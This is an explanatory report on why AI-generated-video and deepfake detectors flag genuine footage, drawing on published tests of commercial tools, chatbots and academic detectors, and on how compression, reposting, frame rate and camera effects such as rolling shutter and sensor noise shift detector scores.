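Detectors can have a high false positive rate even on video that hasn't been reposted. *Latent Advection Deficit* (Umar, Sahar and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on DAVIS, a research collection of high-resolution clips of natural scenes. The detector estimates how things moved between two frames, shifts a compressed version of the earlier frame to match, and measures how much the result differs from the later frame. Generated video may leave a larger difference because its textures drift and its shapes change in ways that motion doesn't explain. The full detector adds three other measures of movement and change, and a simple classifier combines all four.

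Umar and colleagues tested a detector on 353 genuine clips and 32 fakes made with Stable Video Diffusion. They chose thresholds that caught 90% of the fakes in the training portion, then applied them to held-back clips. The detector caught 29 of the 32 fakes and flagged 92 of the 353 genuine clips, a false positive rate of 26% (95% confidence interval 20% to 33%). With a target of 95%, it caught 31 fakes and flagged 134 genuine clips, or 38%. The main measure on its own had a false positive rate of 37% at the 90% target.

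The detector wrongly flagged one in four genuine clips despite a respectable AUC of 0.85 on this test. The test has so few fakes that each one shifts the true positive rate by three percentage points, which makes the threshold imprecise. The test was easy in one respect, because the classifier was trained on other clips from the same two collections. On a wider set of 967 clips, its AUC was 0.70 for clips with little movement and 0.89 for clips with fast movement. Umar and colleagues advise against using its scores as the sole basis for accusing anyone of fabricating a video.

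### Commercial tools on real political video

Moderators and reporters are more likely to use a commercial service or a chatbot than a program from a research paper. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both at Purdue University in September 2025, using 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a collection of mostly American political clips that circulated on social media from 2018 onwards. The database also includes recordings that people called fake but might be authentic, so some of its genuine videos are probably harder to judge than average. Ten professional annotators labelled each clip by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checking sites and their own knowledge of events.

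The study reports each tool's accuracy and "false acceptance rate", but no figure labelled a false positive rate. It also explains the false acceptance rate inconsistently. It treats a rate of 65.96% for Hive, a commercial detector, as a sign that Hive tends to label real videos as fake, but in discussing GPT-5 it says a high rate means that the model passes deepfakes as authentic.

The false acceptance rate must measure fakes passed as real. One free model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, labeled every video fake, and its false acceptance rate is 0%. If the rate measured genuine videos flagged as fake, it would be 100%. Because the model was right only on the fakes, its accuracy of 81.5% is also the share of the 173 videos that were fake, so 141 were fake and 32 were genuine.

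With those counts, one can work out how many genuine videos each tool flagged. AI or Not, another commercial detector, has a false acceptance rate of 17.02%, which is 24 of 141 fakes missed and 117 caught. Its accuracy of 75.14% means 130 correct verdicts out of 173. If 117 of those were fakes, the other 13 were genuine videos, and AI or Not must have flagged the remaining 19. As a formula, with FAR for the false acceptance rate:

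$$\text{genuine videos flagged} = 32 - \big(173 \times \text{accuracy} - 141 \times (1 - \text{FAR})\big)$$

The other tools' figures come out as whole numbers too, apart from rounding, which is a good check on the counts:

| Tool | Fakes caught, of 141 | Genuine videos flagged, of 32 | 95% interval for the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 117 (83%) | 19 (59%) | 42% to 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 (75%) | 10 (31%) | 18% to 49% |
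| Qwen-VL-Max | 95 (67%) | 8 (25%) | 13% to 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 102 (72%) | 6 (19%) | 9% to 35% |
| Hive | 48 (34%) | 3 (9%) | 3% to 24% |
| GPT-5 | 89 (63%) | 2 (6%) | 2% to 20% |

These false positive counts are derived, since Lin and colleagues do not state them. They contradict the remark about Hive, which missed 93 of the 141 fakes but wrongly flagged only 3 genuine videos. A reader who relied on that remark would avoid Hive for fear of false accusations and might choose the detector AI or Not, which flagged more than half of the genuine videos.

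GPT-5 did best on this measure, with a likelihood ratio of about 10 against 1.4 for AI or Not. It also had the highest AUC on video (0.85). The six free models did far worse. Five flagged at least 28 of the 32 genuine videos, and the other flagged 20. A third commercial tool, Incode, rejected clips in which it found no usable face, and its published figures fit more than one set of counts.

The intervals are wide because the sample has only 32 genuine videos, and the labels are somewhat uncertain. The study's text gives 146 fake and 27 genuine videos, but the percentages for these tools do not fit that split. Perhaps the researchers reclassified five videos as fake after running the tests. In that case, AI or Not would have wrongly flagged 14 to 19 of the 27 genuine videos, still more than half. Some labels also required judgement. For example, Lin and colleagues labelled real news broadcasts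 that show a deepfake by the main purpose of the whole video.

All these results date from September 2025. Vendors update their tools often, so the table describes AI or Not and Hive as they were then.

### Academic and government detectors on the same videos

Lin and colleagues also ran 12 academic detectors, all trained on faces. Their figures fit a smaller set of 132 fakes and 28 genuine videos, probably because the test left out videos where the software found no face. By the same back-calculation, each detector flagged between 21 and 28 of the 28 genuine videos, a false positive rate of 75% to 100%. Lin and colleagues call the detectors' false acceptance rates "favorable", but those rates are low for the same reason that LLaVA's is zero. The best accuracy among the 12 was 82.5%, the same as calling every video in that set fake.

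The scoring method contributed to this. Lin and colleagues took ten frames from each video, and if any scored above 0.5, they averaged only those frames. The average was then also above 0.5, so one suspicious frame was enough to flag the video. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine frames would flag 65% of genuine videos if its errors on the ten frames were independent. Frames from one video resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller. The rule makes sense for catching fakes with only a few altered frames, but it inflates false positives. It also applied to the chatbots, which makes GPT-5's two false positives more impressive.

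The study's three detectors from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, varied widely in their false positive rates. Their figures are consistent with a test set of 143 fakes and 23 genuine videos. One detector, from the software company Kitware, classified all 166 videos as real, so its false positive rate was 0%. GANattribution flagged 17 of the 23 genuine videos, a rate of about 74%.

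### Newer tests of commercial tools

Published tests of commercial tools since then provide less evidence about genuine video. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Only a few of the tools could analyse video, and those performed well on genuine recordings, such as clips from an iPhone and news footage downloaded from the internet. The article gives no rates, and its test clips seem easier to classify than disputed political videos that had passed through social media. Its results are still some evidence that commercial tools don't routinely flag everyday footage.

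Chatbots seem to err mostly by missing fakes rather than by flagging genuine video. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora generator in 78% to 95% of prompts. These figures don't directly measure errors on genuine video, but they are consistent with GPT-5's results in the Purdue test, where it missed 52 of 141 fakes and seldom flagged a genuine video.

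The most detailed recent check of false positives used photographs rather than video. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 genuine photos connected with the Iran war through five tools and counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated" (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, May 2026). ScamAI flagged 6 of the 15, ZeroGPT 3 and AI or Not 1, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. In total, 10 of the 75 verdicts were wrong, or 13%.

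This test is small and covers images, not video. A tool that flags none of 15 photos could still have an actual false positive rate of about 20%. Results for photos also may not carry over to video, even for the same vendor. The Purdue figures for images, calculated the same way, imply that AI or Not flagged only 1 of 32 genuine images, compared with 19 of 32 genuine videos.

The audit also shows a trade-off between false positives and missed fakes. Blachez and colleagues used AI to change the meaning of the 15 photos, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site. AI or Not caught all 15 altered photos and ZeroGPT caught 14. Sightengine, which had flagged no genuine photos, caught only 5. Hive also missed some, but the article gives its result as both nine images and 73%, which would be eleven.

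Light edits produced the widest disagreement. The team asked an AI tool to improve the lighting in each photo and blur unimportant parts of the background. ScamAI labelled 93% of the edited photos as AI-generated, AI or Not 87% and ZeroGPT 80%, while Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% each. Whether these count as false positives depends on what each tool is meant to flag. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that the company classifies a real image with an AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder said its base model is meant for images that AI generated or heavily edited. A user who sees only the words "AI-generated" can't tell which definition applies.

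The vendors blamed the condition of the files for the other errors. Ng said tools generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive cited resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

Blachez and colleagues describe a false positive on a video that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted of himself in a café during the war, after false claims spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users ran the clip through Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated, and some cited the result as proof that he was dead. Other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the clip was authentic. Somebody seems to have applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background, and NewsGuard thinks this led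 Hive to flag it.

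## What compression does to the signals detectors read

Compression damages the evidence that detectors use. Much of that damage helps fakes pass as genuine, but it can also cause false positives, depending on what a detector has learned to treat as a sign of a fake. ZeroGPT's chief executive listed compression among the reasons the company's tool misjudged genuine war photos.

### What compression removes and what it adds

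Compression removes the faint patterns that generators leave, so a detector that relies on them misses more fakes. Its false positive rate should stay the same or fall.

Encoders also add artifacts that the camera never recorded. Coarse rounding leaves seams between blocks, and the filter that hides the seams also smooths skin and foliage. Where the encoder skips a block, a patch of background freezes while the rest of the scene moves. Sharpness can pulse when a well-preserved I-frame follows several coarser frames. A detector may mistake any of these artifacts for manipulation, especially if they were common in the fakes it was trained on and rare in the genuine clips.

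Lost detail can cause false positives too. A detector may have learned that natural irregularity means a camera filmed the scene, and compression removes that irregularity along with the generator's traces. An illustration comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*. For each pixel they compute how the frame-to-frame change itself changes:

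$$\Delta^2 x_t = x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}$$

In the genuine examples, this quantity is spread over both the moving subject and the background, while in clips from the generators Sora and AnimateDiff it is concentrated on the moving subject. If sensor noise makes a pixel on a wall flicker through the values 100, 102 and 99, the result is 99 − 2 × 102 + 100 = −5. If the encoder instead skips that block and copies the old patch twice, all three values become 100 and the result is 0. On this measure, a heavily compressed genuine clip with a still background would look more like a generated one. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has yet shown how often it happens.

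Liu and colleagues mapped the fine noise in a real frame and a matching frame generated by Wan2.2, before and after 20 simulated reposts. Before reposting, the generator had left scattered edge-like marks over smooth areas such as sky and smoke. Afterwards those marks were gone, and both frames showed the outline of the main object (a launcher) and patterns aligned with the encoder's blocks. A detector that relied on the scattered marks would now pass both frames, while one that treated block patterns as a sign of manipulation would flag both.

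### How a second encoding leaves a pattern

Forensic analysts studied compression traces long before convincing synthetic video existed. Wang and Farid showed in 2006 that compressing an MPEG video twice leaves statistical patterns that a single compression does not. They proposed these patterns as evidence of tampering, because a camera compresses its recording once and anyone who edits the compressed video has to decode it and compress it again.

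One pattern appears in the rounded coefficients. Suppose the camera's encoder uses a quantization step of 5, so that every coefficient in the decoded video is a multiple of 5. An editing program then compresses the video with a step of 3:

| Decoded value from the camera's file | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
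| Rounded | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The values 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur. A count of how often each value appears therefore has gaps, and the gaps repeat every five values. If the camera used a step of $q_1$ and the editor a step of $q_2$, the pattern repeats every

$$\frac{q_1}{\gcd(q_1, q_2)}$$

values, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. A coarser second step leaves a weaker pattern. With a step of 3 followed by a step of 5, no value is missing, but every third value turns up about half as often as its neighbours where the original coefficients were evenly spread. If the two steps are equal, this pattern disappears.

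Recompression can also leave a pattern over time. An encoder compresses each I-frame on its own, so the rounding errors in an I-frame have little in common with those in the frame before it. Suppose a camera inserts an I-frame every 12 frames, and an editor cuts out five frames and compresses the clip again. The new encoder starts its own groups of pictures, so some of the camera's I-frames become P-frames. The encoder predicts each of these from a frame with unrelated errors, which leaves a larger remainder to store. The size of the remainder jumps every 12 frames, and an analyst can find that rhythm with a frequency analysis.

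Double compression was useful evidence of editing when few genuine videos had been through a second encoder. If a test finds it in 95% of edited clips and 2% of untouched camera files, the likelihood ratio is 47.5, and a positive result is strong evidence of editing. But among clips saved from a platform that re-encodes every upload, the test also finds double compression in about 95% of the genuine ones. The ratio drops to about 1, and a positive result is not evidence of tampering. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio certainly falls, because large platforms re-encode nearly everything they receive.

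Failing to find the pattern is not informative either, because shrinking a video before compressing it moves the old block edges out of line with the new ones, and coarse rounding can hide any remaining trace. The test is still useful when someone claims that a file came straight from a camera. Evidence of a second encoding contradicts that claim, though the cause could be as harmless as trimming the ends of the clip.

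A trained detector can unintentionally learn to treat an extra round of compression as a sign of a fake if its training fakes went through that extra round and its genuine training clips did not. It would then be likely to flag genuine clips that have been reposted.

### Tests on face detectors

Until about 2023, most compression tests used detectors that look for swapped or altered faces. In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?*, Le, Tariq and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on uncompressed frames from FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 genuine videos and face-swapped or re-enacted versions of them. The detector classified 98% of uncompressed test frames correctly. After H.264 compression at a setting of 23, FFmpeg's default quality, its accuracy fell to about 61% and its AUC from 0.99 to 0.79.

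Le and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of fine artifacts, which they say leads to a high rate of false positives. They give no separate figures for genuine and fake frames, and their explanation fits missed fakes better, because a fake that has lost its artifacts should pass as genuine. They may be using "false positive" to mean a missed fake, as some papers treat genuine video as the positive class.

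The detector's errors were lopsided. Half the test frames were fake, so an accuracy of 61.5% means that the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 77%. A detector with an AUC of 0.79 would normally reach an accuracy of about 71% at a well-placed threshold. The shortfall suggests that compression moved the scores of genuine and fake frames in the same direction, leaving the threshold in the wrong place. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the published figures are consistent with error rates of about 4% on one class and 73% on the other. The figures are not enough to determine which class had the higher error rate.

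Le and colleagues also compared two ways of fitting a face to a detector's input size. Cropping a patch from the centre kept the differences in fine detail between collections, while resizing the whole face reduced them. Platforms also resize video, so some of the damage people attribute to compression probably comes from shrinking the picture.

In Lu (2023), in *Impact of Video Processing Operations in Deepfake Detection*, the same collection served to test three face detectors against 12 kinds of processing. Lu trained them on versions of the collection at different qualities. These are the AUCs for some of the operations:

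| Detector | Quality of training video | H.264 at CRF 23 | H.264 at CRF 40 | Lower resolution (×2) | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | uncompressed | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| XceptionNet | CRF 23 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| XceptionNet | CRF 40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CapsuleNet | uncompressed | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| CapsuleNet | CRF 23 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
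| CapsuleNet | CRF 40 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| SBIs | uncompressed | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SBIs | CRF 23 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

XceptionNet's AUC at CRF 23 rose from 0.69 to 0.98 when its training video had the same compression. But that version scored only 0.71 on video at CRF 40, and the version trained at CRF 40 did worse on the lighter compression. Training on compressed video helps most when developers know how compressed the real footage will be, which is hard to know for clips that have passed through an unknown number of apps.

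SBIs behaves differently because it trains only on genuine video, using fakes made by blending a face with a slightly altered copy of itself. It performed better on a codec not used in its training and gained little from training on compressed video.

Lu's results for mirrored clips suggest that compression can easily confound tests of other changes to a video. Flipping a face from left to right should hardly matter to a detector, yet XceptionNet trained on uncompressed video had an AUC of only 0.65 on flipped clips, compared with 0.96 when trained at CRF 23. This is probably because the flipped clips had been compressed, in which case the 0.65 would mostly reflect compression. Lu's figures are all AUCs, which don't separate errors on genuine clips from errors on fakes.

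Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had not appeared in public for several months when a video of his new year address came out. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), soldiers believed the video was fake, and it triggered a coup in January 2019. Bongo later confirmed that the video was real.

Chuming, Wu and Hong (2022), in *Practical Deepfake Detection*, ran the address through a detector made of seven neural networks trained on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a large dataset released by Facebook. The detector confidently judged the original genuine but judged heavily degraded copies fake.

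Chuming and colleagues also degraded videos from FaceForensics++ by lowering the bitrate and resolution, raising the CRF, and "datamoshing", which scrambles the links between frames so that the motion from one picture smears another. The detector withstood the kinds of damage its developers had simulated in training but remained vulnerable to severe quality loss. The Bongo test used a single video, and some of the copies were probably more degraded than an ordinary repost. But it shows that degradation alone can make a detector that correctly judged genuine footage label it fake. This matters most where slow connections force people to share heavily compressed video.

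### What repeated reposting does

Current detectors target video in which the whole scene may be generated, and people often see such video after several reposts. To measure the effect of reposting alone, Liu and colleagues scored the same clips with the strongest detector from each of their four families, before any platform compression and after 5 to 30 re-encodes with mixed platform settings. They also ran the detectors on AIGVDBench, a public benchmark, to check that each one worked on ordinary test material.

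WaveRep scored 0.98 on AIGVDBench and 0.93 on the new clips before compression. Within five re-encodes, its score fell by 0.41, to nearly chance level. The diagonal patterns it relies on can survive a single compression, but they fade with repeated compression. After ten rounds, the fine detail of a generated frame was closer to that of a real frame than to the generator's original output.

Re-encoding lowered the other three detectors' scores much less. Skyra-RL, a vision-language model, fell from 0.74 on AIGVDBench to 0.63 on the uncompressed new clips because the generators and subjects were unfamiliar. Re-encoding lowered its score by only another 0.06. GenD lost 0.08, and D3 stayed near 0.69. All four detectors' scores were flat between 5 and 30 re-encodes.

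In the full benchmark, WaveRep missed most of the fakes and flagged almost no genuine clips. The vision-language models tested on crisis footage also became more biased towards "real" after simulated sharing. For detectors like these, reposting makes a false positive less likely, but a verdict of "genuine" is then very weak evidence that a clip is real.

Re-encoding probably does not explain most of D3's false positives, because it hardly changed the detector's ability to separate genuine clips from fake ones. However, the published sweep gives only AUCs, so it does not rule out that each repost raised the scores of genuine and fake clips equally. That would leave the AUC at 0.69 but push more genuine clips above the threshold.

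The largest drop came somewhere between zero and five re-encodes, and many real clips are likely to be in that range. The full benchmark allows a rough estimate of the effect of a single repost. WaveRep's AUC there was 0.64, and 40% of the clips had been re-encoded once. If its AUC was about 0.52 on the clips re-encoded five or more times, it must have been around 0.8 on fakes re-encoded once. This estimate assumes that reposting changes the scores of fakes but not those of genuine clips.

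### Changing one step at a time

Cakiroglu and colleagues looked directly at genuine clips, and at which part of the processing makes a detector flag them. They did not use the released detectors. They trained a simple classifier on the features that each detector computes, set its threshold at their usual 5% false positive rate, and kept it fixed while they scored genuine clips in four forms:

1. The clip as the collection distributes it.
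2. The clip after one H.264 re-encode at CRF 23, with the frame rate and picture size unchanged.
3. The same re-encode, with the clip also reduced to 8 frames a second.
4. The same again, with the picture also squeezed to 512 × 512 pixels and an I-frame every 12 frames.

The table gives the share of genuine clips that each classifier flagged in the collection it was trained on, so any increase comes from the processing.

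| Features | Training benchmark | As distributed | H.264 re-encode | Plus 8 frames a second | Plus square resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReStraV | GenVidBench | 4% | 3% | 78% | 78% |
| ReStraV | AIGVDBench | 5% | 5% | 72% | 72% |
| WaveRep, final scores | GenVidBench | 4% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| WaveRep, final scores | AIGVDBench | 6% | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| WaveRep, internal features | GenVidBench | 5% | 4% | 5% | 15% |
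| WaveRep, internal features | AIGVDBench | 5% | 4% | 6% | 65% |
| CLIP | GenVidBench | 5% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| CLIP | AIGVDBench | 6% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

One ordinary H.264 re-encode barely changed any of these rates. This is the best evidence here that a single repost at normal quality does not by itself cause false positives, at least for these four sets of features.

ReStraV's jump from 5% to 72% came from the frame rate. ReStraV takes 24 frames from a two-second window in the middle of a clip and measures how far and in what direction the picture moves between them. A clip at 8 frames a second has only 16 different frames in that window, so at least eight of the 24 are repeats. Nothing changes between a frame and its copy, which breaks up the path ReStraV measures.

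ReStraV had learned to associate repeated frames with fakes. Most generators in GenVidBench produce 8 to 10 frames a second, while the genuine clips run at 30, so in training only the generated clips contained repeats. Michels and colleagues had already found that a single feature that detects repeats comes close to ReStraV's full accuracy.

People rarely repost phone video at 8 frames a second, but security cameras and dashcams often record at low rates. ReStraV needs at least 12 frames a second to avoid repeating frames, and the dashcam clips in the SAFE contest ran at 10.

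WaveRep's final scores changed with the codec. It flagged 24% to 27% of the genuine YouTube clips in the DVF collection, which distributes them in the older MPEG-4 Part 2 format, but at most 6% of them after one H.264 re-encode. This may be because H.264 smooths block edges during encoding, while MPEG-4 Part 2 leaves that to the player. The older clips would then contain unsmoothed block edges that were rare in WaveRep's training data.

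A detector trained on genuine MPEG-4 clips and H.264 fakes could learn to treat H.264 as a sign of a fake, as Corvi and colleagues warned. A change of codec can therefore raise or lower the false positive rate, depending on which format the detector associates with fakes.

The last step, which resizes video to 512 × 512, affected WaveRep's internal features most. A classifier using those features went from flagging 6% of AIGVDBench's genuine clips to 65%, while one using the same network's final scores flagged 12%. Squeezing a widescreen picture into a square narrows everything in it and discards detail, but the step also changes the spacing of I-frames, so the resize may not be the whole cause. Vertical cropping and stretching are common in social media apps, though 512 × 512 is harsher than what most platforms do.

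CLIP features, which describe what a picture shows more than how it was encoded, were the most stable. None of the steps changed the false positive rate by more than seven percentage points on any collection, but these features are less useful for catching fakes.

### Why some detectors seem to withstand compression

Jiang and colleagues report much better results than the reposting tests would suggest. Their detector runs each clip through an autoencoder, subtracts the reconstruction from the original, and classifies what remains. They train the autoencoder together with the classifier so that the remainders of genuine and generated clips differ more clearly. They tested the detector on genuine and fake clips that had all been re-encoded once with H.264 at the same setting.

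On FakeParts, a collection that includes partly altered videos, the average AUC was 0.974 without compression and 0.970 at CRF 28. On a set of more realistic fakes from recent generators, the average fell gradually from about 0.94 but was still above 0.92 at CRF 28. Compressing or shrinking individual frames also made little difference.

The amount of processing explains part of the contrast with WaveRep's collapse. One encode at CRF 28 discards a lot of detail, but a chain of five or more encodes combines several encoders, frame-rate limits and reductions to 720p. Lu's table shows that the same detector can behave very differently at two levels of compression. Jiang and colleagues did not test repeated encoding, so their result applies mainly to a clip on its first or second repost.

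The test clips also differ in difficulty. Of the two detectors tested in both sets of experiments, D3 had an average AUC of 0.87 on FakeParts but 0.69 on the Liu benchmark, and Ivy-xDetector had 0.94 and 0.65. Compression cannot explain D3's gap, because D3 scored 0.69 on the Liu clips even before re-encoding. The newer generators and unfamiliar subjects must account for most of it. Jiang and colleagues' detector would probably score lower on the same clips too.

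A detector with a high AUC can also produce many false positives. If genuine and fake scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 that catches 90% of fakes flags about 24% of genuine clips. If its threshold is set to flag only 1% of genuine clips, it catches about 37% of fakes. Jiang and colleagues publish no false positive rates, so the actual figures could be better or worse.

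When a detector uses a fixed threshold, its false positive rate can also rise without any change in AUC. For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.45 makes no errors on four genuine clips with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and four fakes with scores from 0.5 to 0.8. If a repost adds 0.2 to every score, the AUC is still 1 because the ranking is unchanged, but the detector now flags two of the four genuine clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed, so they could see false positives rise after processing.

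Benchmark builders try to remove the influence of compression by converting every clip to one codec. The genuine clips in AIGVDBench come from OpenVid-HD, which stores video as MPEG-4 Part 2, so Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, converted both genuine and generated clips to H.264. A detector then can't separate the clips by codec name, but their compression histories still differ. The genuine clips had already been through MPEG-4 Part 2, on top of any earlier compression, while many generated clips had not.

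Genuine and generated clips in AIGVDBench also had different frame structures after every clip was converted to H.264. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 12 predicted frames from each clip and found that genuine clips averaged 8.7 P-frames and 3.3 B-frames, while generated clips had roughly the reverse. The conversion had left the encoder free to choose a different mix of frame types for different clips.

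## Rolling shutter, sensor noise and denoising

Some false positives come from camera effects that are present before any platform compresses the file. Liu and colleagues found that three detectors flagged genuine clips far more often when the clips showed effects such as rolling shutter or heavy grain. They think the detectors mistake these effects for a generator's errors, though this explanation fits some detectors better than others.

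### How cameras distort genuine video

If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read a frame from top to bottom, an object crossing the picture at 1,000 pixels a second moves 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 pixels in that time. An upright pole on a passing truck therefore leans by 20 pixels if it spans the full height of the frame.

At a steady speed the pole leans equally in every frame, so a detector that measures change between frames registers little. The lean changes when the speed does. If a shaking hand moves the picture right at 1,000 pixels a second and then left at the same speed, the pole swings from a 20-pixel lean one way to a 20-pixel lean the other. An engine that shakes the phone 50 times a second completes a full cycle during each readout, which bends the pole into a wave. Rigid objects also bend in generated video, so a detector that looks for this error could flag the genuine footage too.

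A flash that starts or stops during the readout lights only some of the rows. *DynOLAT* (2026), which filmed people under rapidly switching lights, produced many such frames. Video compression often smoothed the line between the lit and unlit parts so much that simple edge detection couldn't find it, so the team had to train a classifier on 1,000 labelled frames. Footage of explosions or police lights probably contains similar partly lit frames.

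When a camera's autofocus hunts, the texture of a brick wall disappears and returns. Textures in generated clips also drift and dissolve. The genuine videos that the detector in *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) misjudged tended to be blurry or to have plain, textured backgrounds, although this is based on examples, not a count.

Colour fringing happens because a lens bends each colour slightly differently. If the red image is 0.1% larger than the green one, the two line up at the centre of the frame but are 0.9 pixels apart 900 pixels from the centre. Branches against a bright sky then get a coloured outline, which changes as the camera pans. VideoFACT, which looks for regions whose fine traces seem out of place, could react to this outline.

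Sensor noise is worst in the dark because light arrives at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, from frame to frame, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Raising the ISO amplifies the variation along with the picture, so a blank wall flickers.

Electronic stabilisation crops and shifts each frame to cancel hand movement. It can't undo the blur that the movement caused, so a steady picture may go soft for a frame with no visible reason. It also removes the small jolts that some detectors use as evidence of a hand-held camera.

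### The camera-effects test

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary genuine clips with genuine clips that showed autofocus hunting, colour fringing, rolling shutter or high sensor noise. At the released thresholds, the false positive rate on the affected clips was higher by 39 percentage points for D3, 19.5 points for SPLIT and 19.7 points for VideoFACT.

The study pooled the four effects, so the share due to rolling shutter is unknown. It did not test noise reduction or stabilisation. It gathered the affected clips from public footage instead of filming the same scenes with and without each effect, so some of the increase may come from other differences between the two sets.

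Camera effects probably account for a minority of D3's false positives. D3 flagged 44% of the genuine clips in the benchmark. If a quarter of those clips had camera effects, which is a guess, D3 must have flagged about 73% of them and 34% of the rest. Removing the effects would have lowered its overall rate by only ten percentage points.

### Why D3's result is puzzling

The detector *D3* (Zheng, Suo and colleagues, 2025) samples up to two seconds of video at 8 frames a second, shrinks each frame to 224 × 224 pixels and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers. It measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring frames, then how much that distance changes from one pair to the next. The score is the standard deviation of those changes. It tends to be lower for generated video than for genuine video, so D3 treats a low score as a sign of a fake.

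The supplement to *D3* (2025) gives an average of 932 for genuine clips from the Chinese video site Youku and averages between 158 and 347 for clips from five generators. A sixth generator averaged 1,051 because its frames hardly fit together, and D3 did poorly on its clips.

Wobble should therefore make D3 more likely to classify a video as genuine. Shrinking the frame also reduces the skew, so that a 20-pixel lean in a frame 1,920 pixels wide becomes less than 3 pixels. Yet D3 had the largest increase in false positives of the three detectors.

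Noise offers a possible explanation. Suppose the distance between neighbouring frames alternates between 1 and 3 because of movement in the scene, so that it changes by 2 each time. Now add grain that differs in every frame and contributes a steady distance of 4. Independent changes combine like the sides of a right triangle, so the distances become

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

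The change from one pair to the next falls from 2 to about 0.9. Steady grain would hide the variation that D3 uses to recognize genuine video. Blur might do the same by removing detail that would otherwise change. The affected clips may also have contained less motion, since D3 performs poorly on completely static video, according to the supplement. No published test separates these explanations.

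By the same logic, D3 should score stabilised phone footage as closer to generated video. Such footage could also cause false positives in *MTOR* (2026), a newer detector that treats excessive regularity over time as a sign of generation.

The previous detector can flag a genuine clip for being too smooth, but *SPLIT* (Hyun and Kim, 2026) is designed to flag rough changes over time and neighbouring image patches that change inconsistently. When a phone shakes during a slow readout, the top and bottom of the frame move by different amounts, which could produce such inconsistency in genuine video. Liu and colleagues' explanation therefore fits SPLIT well.

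### What noise reduction takes away

Phones reduce noise mainly by averaging aligned frames. Averaging four frames halves the random noise, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Where something moves too fast to align, the phone smooths neighbouring pixels instead, which removes fine detail such as skin pores, hair and leaves.

Forensic examiners also rely on slight, fixed differences in sensitivity between a sensor's pixels, which form a pattern that identifies the individual camera. To find this pattern, an examiner subtracts a smoothed copy of each frame from the original and averages what remains over many frames, which cancels out the random noise. Noise reduction removes much of the pattern, and stabilisation moves it to different pixels in each frame.

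*Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) recounts earlier findings that the standard method for matching photos to cameras was ineffective on the iPhone X, and that Apple's portrait mode, which artificially blurs the background, caused false matches. These findings concern which camera took a picture and don't show that anyone called a genuine picture AI-generated. However, an examiner who expects a sensor pattern and finds none could wrongly doubt that a camera was involved.

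Some detectors depend on related traces. Li and Yang (2026) argue in *Mind the Rift* that fine pixel variation in natural video is tied to movement, because the same optics and sensor produced both, and that generators break this link. A phone that removes more grain where it can align the frames also changes the link, but it isn't obvious whether the footage would score as more or less genuine.

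Vision-language models may treat a clean picture as a sign that a video is fake. *Skyra* reports that BusterX++ recognises some fakes by their overly smooth textures, and one written verdict reproduced in the paper mentions the grain that a real recording should have. A genuine phone video shot at night with strong noise reduction can also have smooth textures and no grain.

No published study appears to have tested detectors on the same genuine videos before and after noise reduction, whether conventional or learned. The closest evidence comes from still photographs and is mixed.

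### Tests on phone photographs

Keuper and Keuper (2025) argue in *Deepfakes* that phones now compute pictures more than they take them, using neural networks closely related to image generators. They photographed the same scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in good and poor light. A detector called DCT classified every photo taken in good light as real, but only half of those taken in poor light. They attribute the difference to automatic enhancement.

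In a test of a few dozen photos, DCT was the only one of six detectors that did worse in poor light. Two did better and three did not change. The photos were RAW files, which normally skip much of a phone's processing, so either noise or enhancement could explain DCT's errors.

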